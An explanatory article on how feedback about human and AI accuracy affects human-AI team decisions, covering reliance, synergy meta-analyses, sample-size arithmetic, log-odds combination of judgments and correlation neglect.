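# Real-time feedback on human and AI performance, and its effect on the accuracy of human-AI teams

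## What is feedback on human and AI performance, and what is it meant to fix?

Feedback on human and AI performance is information about how often a person and an AI adviser have been right, given to the person during a series of similar decisions. It applies to human-AI teams, in which a person and an AI system work on the same cases, such as a radiologist with software that flags suspicious regions, a luggage screener with an automated alarm, or a shop manager with an algorithm that recommends order sizes. In most studies, the AI advises and the person decides. The hope is that people who can see both track records will be better at judging when to take the advice.

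In *Adapting to the algorithm*, for example, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) showed psychology students in Sydney a panel of 300 moving dots. Some dots drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved elsewhere, and the students had to say which way the group was heading. The share of dots moving together was 20 or 25% in the easier displays and 1 or 2% in the harder ones. A student who was unsure could press a key, wait one second and see an arrow showing an algorithm's answer. The students knew that the arrow was right 70% of the time on both easier and harder displays.

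The experiment pauses after every 80 displays, and what students see during the pause depends on the version. One version only invites them to take a break. Another shows the student's own percentage correct, separately for easier and harder displays. A third adds the algorithm's percentages on the same two kinds of display. In the unaided training for that third version, students averaged 91% on the easier displays and 52% on the harder ones, barely better than chance. The algorithm scored 70% on both, which suggests that students should ignore its arrow on easier displays and follow it on harder ones. Students who see only the break screen have to guess one side of this comparison.

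### How the experiments run

In the dot task, participants get advice on request. A more common procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, has three steps: the person makes a first judgment, sees the AI's recommendation, and makes a final decision. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues used this procedure in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, with online participants who played the manager of a bread shop. In each of 30 rounds, the participant entered an order for the day, saw the AI's suggested order, and then either kept their own number or adopted the AI's. The first judgment records what the person would have done alone, which helps researchers tell whether a final decision that matches the advice reflects deference or agreement.

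*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the repeated task as a cycle. At time *t* the environment supplies a case *xᵗ*, the AI suggests an action *h(xᵗ)*, the person chooses an action *uᵗ*, and the environment returns a reward *rᵗ*. The reward depends on the chosen action, on the best action (hidden from the person) and on penalties for things such as time spent. The team's score over *T* cycles is the sum *R = r¹ + r² + … + rᵀ*. If the person sees the reward immediately, it gives them feedback without anyone having to design it. Many experiments and many jobs leave out the reward step.

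The timing of advice also varies. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes advice shown with the case, after a first decision, on demand, and after a delay. One experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* used a hybrid, giving advice only when the person's first decision contradicted the AI's. Comparisons between feedback studies need to account for timing, because timing alone changes how people use advice. According to earlier research summarized in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, while people who must commit to a provisional answer first are less likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

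### Kinds of feedback

Feedback designs differ in whose performance they show, how often they show it, what unit they use, and whether they give separate scores for different types of case.

| Design | Whose performance | How often | Unit | Split by type of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Experiment 2 | the person, with the algorithm's help available | every block of 80 | percentage correct | yes, easier and harder |
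| Liang and colleagues, Experiment 3 | the same, plus the algorithm alone | every block of 80 | percentage correct | yes, easier and harder |
| Altintas and colleagues | the person and the AI | running total | money | no |
| *A Case for Backward Compatibility* | the team | every trial, adding up to a total | reward | no |

Side-by-side feedback shows the person's score and the AI's score together. Once advice is available, the score labelled as the person's is really the team's, because it counts answers they took from the AI. A student in the dot task who requested the arrow on every hard display and always followed it would see a score near 70% and learn nothing about how accurate they are without the AI. To show people their own accuracy, a designer needs the judgments they make before seeing advice, or a stretch of unaided work.

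The main difference in frequency is between outcome feedback, which gives the correct answer or the result after each decision, and summary feedback, which gives a score over many decisions. Outcome feedback lets a person see which cases went wrong, but they have to keep track of the overall score themselves. Summary feedback provides that score but doesn't show which cases went wrong. The score also varies by chance. Over the 40 harder displays in one block, an algorithm with a true accuracy of 70% will typically score about 7 points above or below that. Liang and colleagues added a page of instructions, with a coin-toss analogy, to prepare students for this variation.

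The unit of feedback depends on the task. Percentage correct suits the dots task, where each display has a right answer. In the bread shop, demand is random, so even the best possible order can still lose money on a particular day. The AI is meant to maximize long-run profit rather than predict the next day's sales, so a running total in money suits this task better.

Splitting the score by difficulty can show a student when to use the algorithm. The students' scores of 91% on the easier displays and 52% on the harder ones average 71.5%, close to the algorithm's 70%, so the overall scores give little reason to choose one over the other. But the students were 21 points ahead of the algorithm on the easier displays and 18 points behind on the harder ones. A student who kept those averages and used the arrow on all the harder displays and no others would score about 80%.

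### What feedback is not

Three other kinds of information often appear on the same screen. One is stated accuracy, a figure for the AI given in advance, like the 70% in the dot task. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) points out that this figure may not represent an algorithm's performance in real deployments, where the cases can differ from those that produced the figure. In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, participants heard that the AI was 90% accurate, but its prearranged answers were right on 22 of the 30 cases they saw, or 73%, a difference that a running score would have shown.

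Feedback is a record of cases already decided. It differs from an AI confidence score, which is a forecast about one case, such as a 75% chance that a bag holds a threat. It also differs from an explanation, which gives the reasons for a recommendation or describes how the system reaches it. Someone can understand an explanation fully and still not know how often the system is right. Altintas and colleagues separated explanations from feedback by giving explanations to some groups of participants and the running profits to another.

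### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how confident they are in the AI. Reliance is how often people's final decisions follow its recommendations. The two can move in opposite directions. In the bread shop study, demand stayed between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and ranged from 50 to 950 for others. Participants with the wider range followed the AI more often (in 48% of rounds, against 38%) but trusted it less (3.8 on a seven-point scale, against 4.8). Altintas and colleagues suggest that these participants had even less confidence in themselves.

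Both measures differ from accuracy. Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and each is right on 70. Both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, where the person is right on 20 and the AI on 20. The person ends up with 70 right by either never deferring to the AI or always deferring, but the number of final decisions that match the AI rises from 60 to 100. Now suppose the person defers in exactly 20 of the 40 disagreements, which makes reliance 80%. The team gets 90 right if those are the 20 that the AI has right, 70 on average if the person picks them at random, and 50 if they are the 20 that the AI has wrong.

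The goal is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Nobody can do that perfectly without already knowing the answers, but people can realistically aim for selective reliance, which means using the AI for the kinds of case on which it is better and their own judgment for the rest. This requires calibration, a match between how accurate people believe the AI and they themselves are and how accurate each actually is. A participant in the study by Cabrera and colleagues who took the 90% figure at face value misjudged the AI's accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and may have misjudged their own by more.

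### The problem

A human-AI team shows synergy, which some authors call complementary performance, when it outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. Augmentation is a weaker standard that requires the team to outperform only the unaided person. Many teams achieve augmentation but not synergy. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes this with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. A person with good intentions overrides a very accurate system, and the team does worse than the system would have done alone.

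The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, meaning a study that pools the results of many others. It started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported performance for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

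The teams did slightly worse than the better of their two members (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (*g* = +0.64, a medium to large gain). Results varied enormously between experiments, depending most clearly on which member did better alone. Teams beat both members when the person was the better one (+0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was (−0.54). Explanations and confidence scores, the two aids that researchers had studied most, made no significant difference.

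Newer AI hasn't removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search and code the literature on generative AI, and found that human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the result flips because people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to rely on it. They illustrate this with two of the tasks that Cabrera and colleagues ran, which had the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73%). When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When they identified birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

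Part of this pattern probably has a more mundane explanation, which is that the person makes the final decision. A person who is better than the AI can match the benchmark by ignoring the AI, and exceed it by using the advice well. When the person is worse than the AI, every mistaken override lowers the team's performance relative to the benchmark. The meta-analysis can't separate this effect from a difference in judgment.

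The team figures of 69% and 90% in the two examples appear to come from participants who, on the types of case where the AI was weak, also saw a note giving its accuracy on that type. Cabrera and colleagues report that this group differed from unaided people by about 14 and 8 points, which fits those figures. On one pair of similar woodpeckers, the AI was right only 20% of the time. People without the AI told the birds apart reasonably well, and so did people who had seen the note. People who had the AI but no note did significantly worse, apparently because they believed the AI. The note was far less useful in the hotel task. The AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so with two possible answers, doing the opposite of what it recommended would have been right 80% of the time. Even with the note, accuracy on those reviews did not improve significantly.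 People knew that the AI was weak there but had little reason to think they were any better.

Both failures happen because people don't know whether they or the AI is more accurate on the case at hand, and feedback is meant to help them tell. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only 10 of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis included outcome feedback, so the pooled results provide little evidence about whether feedback can do this.

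## How could seeing both scores make the team more accurate?

When a person and an AI disagree about a case, the person has to choose between their answers. If there is no other reason to prefer either answer, the one from whoever is right more often on cases of that kind is more likely to be correct. To choose well, the person needs estimates of their own accuracy and the AI's, and must be willing to act on the difference. Side-by-side feedback can provide both estimates.

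The estimates only need to put the two parties in the right order. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, but the person overestimates both by 15 points, at 75% and 85%. The person still follows the AI and gets 70% right. Showing them only the AI's true score of 70% would make the team less accurate. They would still believe they are right 75% of the time, so they would switch to their own judgment and get 60% right.

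The same thing can happen to someone who underrates both themselves and the AI. If they put their own accuracy at 50% and the AI's at 55%, they will also follow the AI. If they then learn only that their own accuracy is 60%, they will stop, because they still put the AI's at 55%.

### Why the AI's accuracy is only half of what people need

Many designs for improving how people rely on AI account only for how likely the AI is to be right. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that display the AI's confidence, or that give people longer to think when it is low. The paper also raises the case where the AI is unlikely to be right but the person is even less likely to be. A system that encourages doubt whenever the AI's confidence drops below a threshold will then push the person toward their own answer, which is more likely to be wrong.

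Ma and colleagues argue that self-confidence is usually a poor guide to accuracy, so people may need to see their own score as well as the AI's. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) notes that studies have often brought people's reliance into line with the AI's confidence without improving their final decisions. The paper's explanation is that an AI's confidence may not match its correctness. People would also get this result if they didn't know their own accuracy, and both explanations could be true.

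Ma and colleagues estimated a person's accuracy on each case so that it could be compared with the AI's. In their task, people used demographic and job information to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected a person's guesses on a few cases, fitted a set of if-then rules to them, and let the person correct the rules. For each new case, they found similar cases with known answers and calculated how often the person's rules gave the right answer.

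In an experiment with 293 people, researchers tested three ways of using the two estimates, including simply displaying them. With all three, people relied on the AI more appropriately than with the designs used for comparison, especially when the AI was wrong, and team performance improved. Most measures of how people felt about the process did not differ significantly. Because the estimates were forecasts for single cases rather than a running score, the experiment supports the argument for comparing the human and the AI more directly than it supports feedback.

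### Trust minus self-confidence

By the early 1990s, automation researchers had arrived at a similar comparison by observing what people do. John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators use an automatic system when they trust it more than they trust themselves to control the process by hand, and take over when they trust it less. On this account, operators can leave a highly trusted system unused if they are even more confident in themselves.

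In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied operators running a simulated pasteurization plant. They could leave parts of the plant to automatic controllers or run them manually, and they rated their trust and self-confidence as they went. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. The biases matched operators' general attitudes toward automation, so the fit isn't due to the ratings alone. Lee also found that a fault affected trust over several trials.

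When trust and self-confidence are well calibrated, Lee and Moray's account of how people behave agrees with the comparison argument about how they should behave. Even then, people may not act on the difference between their trust and their self-confidence. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See point out that operators sometimes have no time to engage a system they trust, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

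### Why an overall score can hide the gain

As the dot task illustrated, splitting scores by difficulty can show a reason to use the AI that isn't visible in the overall scores. To see how much this could improve accuracy, suppose a person is right on 95% of easy cases and 52% of hard ones, the AI is right on 70% of each, and easy and hard cases are equally common.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall |
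|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
| AI alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Person on easy cases, AI on hard ones | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

Someone who ignores the AI because their own overall score is higher stays at 73.5% and forfeits 9 points.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) distinguishes two causes of inappropriate reliance that fit this example. A person may follow the AI at the wrong overall rate, or may fail to recognize when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. The best division uses the AI on half of all cases, but a person who used it on a random half would score 71.75%, worse than if they never used it.

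Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give a general version. They divide the cases into kinds, where kind *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the total, the unaided person has an error rate *hᵢ* on it, and the algorithm has an error rate *aᵢ*. If the team can do no better on any kind than the better of its two members, its lowest possible error rate is

Σ *pᵢ* × min(*hᵢ*, *aᵢ*).

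In the example, this is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%, which is 9 points lower than the 26.5% for the person alone. Any such gain requires each party to be better on at least one kind of case.

Donahue and colleagues doubt that real people choose the better party every time, and their examples show how much imperfect choices can increase a team's error. They measure error as loss, where lower is better. In both examples, the person's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50. There are two equally common kinds of case, and on each the person gives three-quarters of the weight to whichever party is better. If the person's losses on the two kinds are 1 and 0.5 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the team's loss is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's alone. Giving all the weight to the better party would have reduced it to 0.425. If the losses vary more around the same averages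 (1.15 and 0.35 for the person, 0.2 and 0.8 for the algorithm), the same three-quarters weighting gives the team a loss of 0.45, which is better than either party's alone.

When accuracy differs greatly between kinds of case, a person can sometimes choose the worse party and still do better than they would alone. In the easy/hard example, a person who chooses the better party with probability *x* on each case will score 61 + 21.5*x* percent. They need to choose correctly about 58% of the time to match the accuracy they would have alone.

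An online experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) suggests that people can achieve some of this gain. Participants made 25 decisions in a hypothetical hiring task, with recommendations from one of several algorithms. They did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that its advice would change people's decisions only where they were uncertain. With its help, they did better than unaided people and better than any of the algorithms alone. However, the algorithm's designers had already worked out where people needed help, which people using split scores would have to do themselves.

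The person also has to recognize which kind of case they are looking at before they know the answer. A separate score for blurry images or unusually long reviews might help, but one for "cases the AI gets wrong" would be useless. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that reflects what particular parts of a system can do, rather than the whole. Split scores are one way to produce this kind of trust, both in the AI and in the person's own judgment.

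### How many decisions does it take?

Scores are noisy, and the gap between two scores is noisier than either one. Take again the person who is right 60% of the time and the AI that is right 70% of the time, and assume that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Each decision then has four possible outcomes:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
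|---|---|---|
| Person right | 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% |
| Person wrong | 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |

The gap between the two scores changes only when exactly one party is right, which happens in 46% of decisions. In the other 54%, both are right or both are wrong, so the result doesn't help show who is better. In 30 decisions there will be about 14 where only one party is right. On average, that is the AI in 8.4 of them and the person in 5.4, so the AI's expected lead is only three decisions.

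We can estimate how often chance reverses that lead by scoring each decision +1 if only the AI is right, −1 if only the person is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, and the variance is 0.46 − 0.10² = 0.45. After *n* decisions, the AI's expected lead is 0.10*n*, with a standard deviation of √(0.45*n*). For *n* = 30, that is a lead of 3 with a standard deviation of 3.67. By the normal approximation, about 17% of people will see themselves ahead, and another 8% will see a tie.

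Thirty decisions is realistic because it was the median length of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, according to Berger and colleagues. Those experiments typically took place in a single session without practice trials. If such an experiment had shown these people a running score, a quarter of them would have reached the end without seeing the better party in the lead.

A gap is commonly treated as real if it is at least twice its standard error. The expected gap reaches that size when 0.10*n* = 2√(0.45*n*), so *n* = 4 × 0.45 / 0.10² = 180. With the more exact multiplier of 1.96, it is 173. By then only about 2% of people will still see themselves ahead. But half will see a gap smaller than the expected one, and a person would need about 350 decisions for an 80% chance of passing the 1.96 threshold. Smaller gaps take far more decisions to detect. If the AI were right 65% of the time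 instead of 70%, the 180 would become about 750.

The assumption of independent errors also matters. If the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, they disagree less, and the less accurate one is less likely to score higher by chance. Suppose their accuracies are still 60% and 70%, but exactly one of them is right on only 20% of cases. Then 76 decisions are enough for the 10-point gap to equal two standard errors. But they can also correct fewer of each other's errors, because at least one of them is right on 75% of cases, compared with 88% when errors are independent.

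Two standard errors is a standard for researchers, but someone who has to choose between two answers now can't wait for it. If everyone in the 60%/70% example chose whichever party had the higher score after 30 decisions, tossing a coin after a tie, about 79% of them would choose the AI. The whole group's average accuracy on later cases would be 67.9%, against 65% if they had picked a party at random, so even weak evidence is worth using. The danger is that someone who is unlucky settles on the less accurate party and stops checking.

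In the easy/hard example, splitting the scores reveals reliable differences sooner, even though each score covers fewer decisions, because the gaps within each kind of case are much larger than the overall gap. Assuming independent errors within each kind, the person's 25-point lead on easy cases reaches two standard errors after about 17 easy cases. The AI's 18-point lead on hard cases reaches that level after about 57 hard cases, or 114 decisions in all. The overall lead of 3.5 points would take about 1,320 decisions, and a person who waited for it would end up more confident in the wrong policy. Where the gap is about the same on every kind of case, splitting the scores only adds noise.

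### What if the AI is better at everything?

If the AI has the lower error rate on every kind of case that the person can recognize, then min(*hᵢ*, *aᵢ*) is always *aᵢ*, so the team's lowest possible error rate is the AI's own. With perfect feedback, the person would learn to defer every time, and there would be no synergy.

Medicine may be approaching this situation for some kinds of diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that works toward a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described the method in an earlier version of the work. The physician or AI starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of a real published case. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it, and another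 model grades the final diagnosis against the published one.

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

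Sampling error is a much smaller problem when the gaps are this large. Assuming independent errors, the expected gap between 83% and 36% reaches two standard errors after about 7 cases, and the gap between 80% and 47% after about 15. A physician who saw both scores and deferred to the AI on every complex case would go from 36% to 83%, a large augmentation of the physician. One who deferred on a random half would reach 59.5%. The study compared the AI with physicians working individually on simulated cases, so these team figures are hypothetical calculations, but they show how much feedback could raise accuracy without any synergy.

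The averages also don't prove that the AI is better on every kind of case. If errors were independent, the physician would be right and the AI wrong on about 6% of complex cases (0.36 × 0.17). A team that followed the physician on all of these and the AI on the rest would reach 89% accuracy, but these cases are hard to identify. If they cluster in a recognizable kind of case where physicians are more accurate, separate scores for each kind could reveal it. If they are scattered, the physician needs evidence from the individual case, including anything they can learn by combining their judgment with the AI's.

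*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that people who accept everything from a more accurate system may perform better, but are merely complying with it, which falls short of appropriate reliance. That description is fair, but overriding the AI raises accuracy only if the person's answers are right more often than the AI answers they replace. A physician who couldn't tell when their own answer was more likely to be right would lose, on average, 47 correct diagnoses for every 100 overrides.

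## How should a person weigh their own judgment against an algorithm's recommendation?

A physician who can't tell when their own answer is better than the AI's can still use whether the two agree as evidence. This is called triangulation here. The person treats their own judgment and the algorithm's recommendation as two readings of the same case and learns from whether they agree.

In the earlier example, the person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. On a yes/no question, they agree when both are right (42% of cases) or both are wrong (12%), so their shared answer is right in 42 of 54 cases, or 78%. They disagree in the other 46% of cases, and the AI is right in 28 of those 46, or 61%.

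This tells the person how sure to be, which can be useful. Someone who can order a further test might order it after a conflict and skip it after an agreement. But it doesn't give them a better answer. When the two agree there is nothing to choose between, and when they conflict the AI is the better bet, so the best policy is to adopt the AI's answer every time and be right 70% of the time. Independence isn't needed for this. Whoever has the higher overall score must have won more of the conflicts, however often the two err together. (The argument does assume that yes and no are equally common, and that each party is equally accurate on both.)

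To exceed 70% accuracy, the person needs more information than their own answer and the algorithm's. They could know how confident each one is, recognize features of the case that make one of them more likely to be right, or have relevant facts that the algorithm lacks.

### Adding up the evidence

The standard way to combine two independent readings is to add their log-odds. If someone has a probability *p* of being right, their odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds to the log-odds.

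| Probability of being right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

When the person and the AI agree, the person adds their log-odds, and when they disagree, the person subtracts the smaller from the larger. With accuracies of 60% for the person and 70% for the AI, agreement gives 0.41 + 0.85 = 1.25 (after rounding), which converts to a 78% chance that their shared answer is right. Disagreement gives 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, or a 61% chance that the AI is right. These figures match the earlier ones, but the rule also works when confidence varies from case to case.

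Suppose a person is 80% sure that a hotel review is fake, and they have been right 80% of the time when they felt this sure. The AI, which is right 70% of the time, calls the review genuine. Adding the log-odds gives 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 in favor of "fake", a probability of 63%, so the person should keep their answer but be less confident in it. If the AI had reported a well-founded confidence of 90% for this review, the sum would have been 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, a 31% probability that the review is fake, and the person should switch.

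Confidence of this kind can produce synergy even when the overall scores stay the same. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on a third of cases and 50% of the time on the rest, which averages to 60%. If they know which cases they are better at, they can keep their own answers there and take the AI's on the rest. With an AI that is right about 70% of the time on those remaining cases, the team will be right 73% of the time overall. All of this gain depends on the person's confidence being accurate, and Ma and colleagues doubt that it is.

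If one answer is more common than the other, the person and the AI may both have allowed for that already, in which case adding their log-odds counts it twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a physician and an AI independently put one patient's chance at 30%. Adding their log-odds would give about 16%. But each has found evidence that raised the chance from 10% to 30%, and the physician should count both increases. Subtracting the log-odds of the 10% base rate once from the sum gives the right answer, 62%.

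An AI can be more useful when combined with a physician's judgment than on its own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare disease that physicians treat only when its probability exceeds a threshold. The AI draws on historical records and laboratory results, and the physician draws on bedside observations. Together, the two sources can raise the probability above the threshold, but neither can do so alone.

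### When both rely on the same evidence

Adding the readings together gives the wrong result when they aren't independent. If a physician and an AI have both seen the same test result, a misleading result will mislead both of them, and their agreement is partly one piece of evidence counted twice.

The earlier case of overlapping errors shows how much this can matter. Exactly one party is right on only 20% of cases, while both are right on 55% and both are wrong on 25%. When the two agree, they are right 69% of the time instead of 78%, which is slightly worse than the AI's accuracy over all cases. When they disagree, the AI is right 75% of the time instead of 61%.

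Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this by treating evidence as a set of cues. For a physics question, the cues might be the relevant principles, telling features of the answer choices and patterns from similar problems. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The best decision depends on a weighted sum of the two parties' log-odds:

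*w*_H × (person's log-odds) + *w*_A × (AI's log-odds).

If the person and the AI are equally capable, both weights are 1/(1 + λ). The weights are 1 when there is no overlap (λ = 0), which is addition, and ½ when overlap is complete (λ = 1), which is an average. If both parties are 70% sure of the same answer, the person should be 84% sure when λ = 0, 76% sure when λ = 0.5 and 70% sure when λ = 1.

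In this symmetrical case, ignoring the overlap makes people overconfident but never changes their answer, because both weights shrink together. It can change the answer when one party is more capable. Kong and colleagues measure capability by a number τ, and a party working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The general weights are

*w*_H = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A) and *w*_A = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A).

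Suppose a person with τ = 1 is right 76% of the time alone, and an AI with τ = 0.5 is right 69% of the time. If the person already has 90% of the AI's evidence, the person's judgment should get a weight of 0.92 and the AI's a weight of 0.17. A person who treats the AI as an independent second opinion gives each a weight of 1.

Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's 30 November article publicizing the research, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis.

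The model predicts when a person who ignores the overlap, but otherwise gives the AI full weight, should work with the AI at all. If the person who is right 76% of the time already has half of the AI's evidence, the team beats both members as long as the AI alone is right less than about 82% of the time. If they already have 90% of it, the team beats both only when the AI alone is right between about 74% and 77% of the time. Below that range, the person would do better alone than the team, and above it, the AI would.

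WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a fuller copy of the press release, states that high overlap and strong neglect make the team worse than either party would be alone. The paper's theorem doesn't support this, because it allows the team to do worse than the better party but not worse than both. The harm is also small in this model. By the paper's formula, a person who gives the AI full weight loses at most about 1.5 percentage points compared with working alone. Double-counting mainly inflates confidence and wastes help that a strong AI could have given.

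Feedback that corrects only a person's distrust of the AI can make the team slightly less accurate, because distrust protects the person from their own double-counting. In the example with 90% overlap, the person scores 76.0% by ignoring the AI, 76.1% by giving it a quarter of full weight, and 75.3% by giving it full weight.

### How much weight do people give the AI?

Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker used either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of first and final answers from 315 workers.

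Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% when they used AI. Those with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4%. Those with Llama reached 79.5%, statistically indistinguishable from Llama's own 78.7%.

Workers' main error in these data was to give the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (0.285 by one method and 0.254 by another). Double-counting was a smaller problem because the estimated overlap between the workers' evidence and the AI's was small, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The overlap was highest in mathematics (about 20%) and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out workers ignoring the overlap completely, but couldn't show how well they allowed for it.

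A gain of 21 points is possible even with so little weight on the AI's advice, because a worker who is unsure needs only a small push to switch answers. If the AI's evidence justifies 95% confidence, its log-odds are 2.94. A weight of 0.285 reduces that to 0.84, which is still enough to change the answer of anyone less than about 70% sure. With full weight, it would change the answer of anyone less than 95% sure. The workers who kept their wrong answers would therefore mostly have been the confident ones.

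The estimate of a quarter probably overstates how stubborn people were. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often the model answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Workers saw only one response, so they couldn't directly tell which questions the AI almost always got right.

The researchers also simulated a rule that settled disagreements using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which gave them information that the rule's two numbers didn't contain.

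Trained professionals seem to make similar mistakes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment with radiologists that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information about the case did. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), the researchers attribute the result to radiologists giving the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignoring the correlation between the two. They conclude that, unless these errors can be corrected, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist decide with AI help.

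People can give the AI too little weight because they underrate it or because they overrate themselves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. If that is typical, showing people their own accuracy will improve their weighting more than showing them the AI's.

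Advice from several AIs is harder to weigh than advice from one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on predictions about income, reoffending and dating. Each AI was a decision tree with exactly 70% accuracy, and the trees for each task came from a single model trained on the same 500 cases. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Participants did better with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain. Strong consensus led them to rely on the AIs too much, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. The shared training data is one plausible reason why extra advisers added so little, though participants also had more advice to read and reconcile.

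### Why a fixed average wastes private information

People often combine two numerical predictions, such as forecasts of next week's sales, by averaging them. This makes sense if the predictions are independent and about equally accurate, but much less sense if the person's main advantage is occasionally knowing something the algorithm doesn't.

In a hypothetical shop, an algorithm predicts demand of 100 every week. This week the manager knows that a street festival, which isn't in the algorithm's data, will add 40 sales, so the manager predicts 140. Next week the manager has no extra information and makes a rough guess of 120. Averaging the two predictions gives 120 for the festival week, which is 20 too low, and 110 for the ordinary week, which is 10 too high if the algorithm is right. The manager should have added the full 40 for the festival and used the algorithm's prediction unchanged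 the week after.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use the term "naïve advice weighting" for averaging one's own prediction with an algorithm's at a constant weight. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. The weight they gave the algorithm stayed close to constant whether or not they had valuable private information, so they followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

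The researchers then tried two remedies. In one experiment, they told participants which features the algorithm used, without revealing how it worked. People became better at deciding when and how to depart from its predictions, and error fell by 25%. In another, they steered participants away from averaging and toward adjusting the algorithm's predictions only on the basis of private information, and error fell by 34%.

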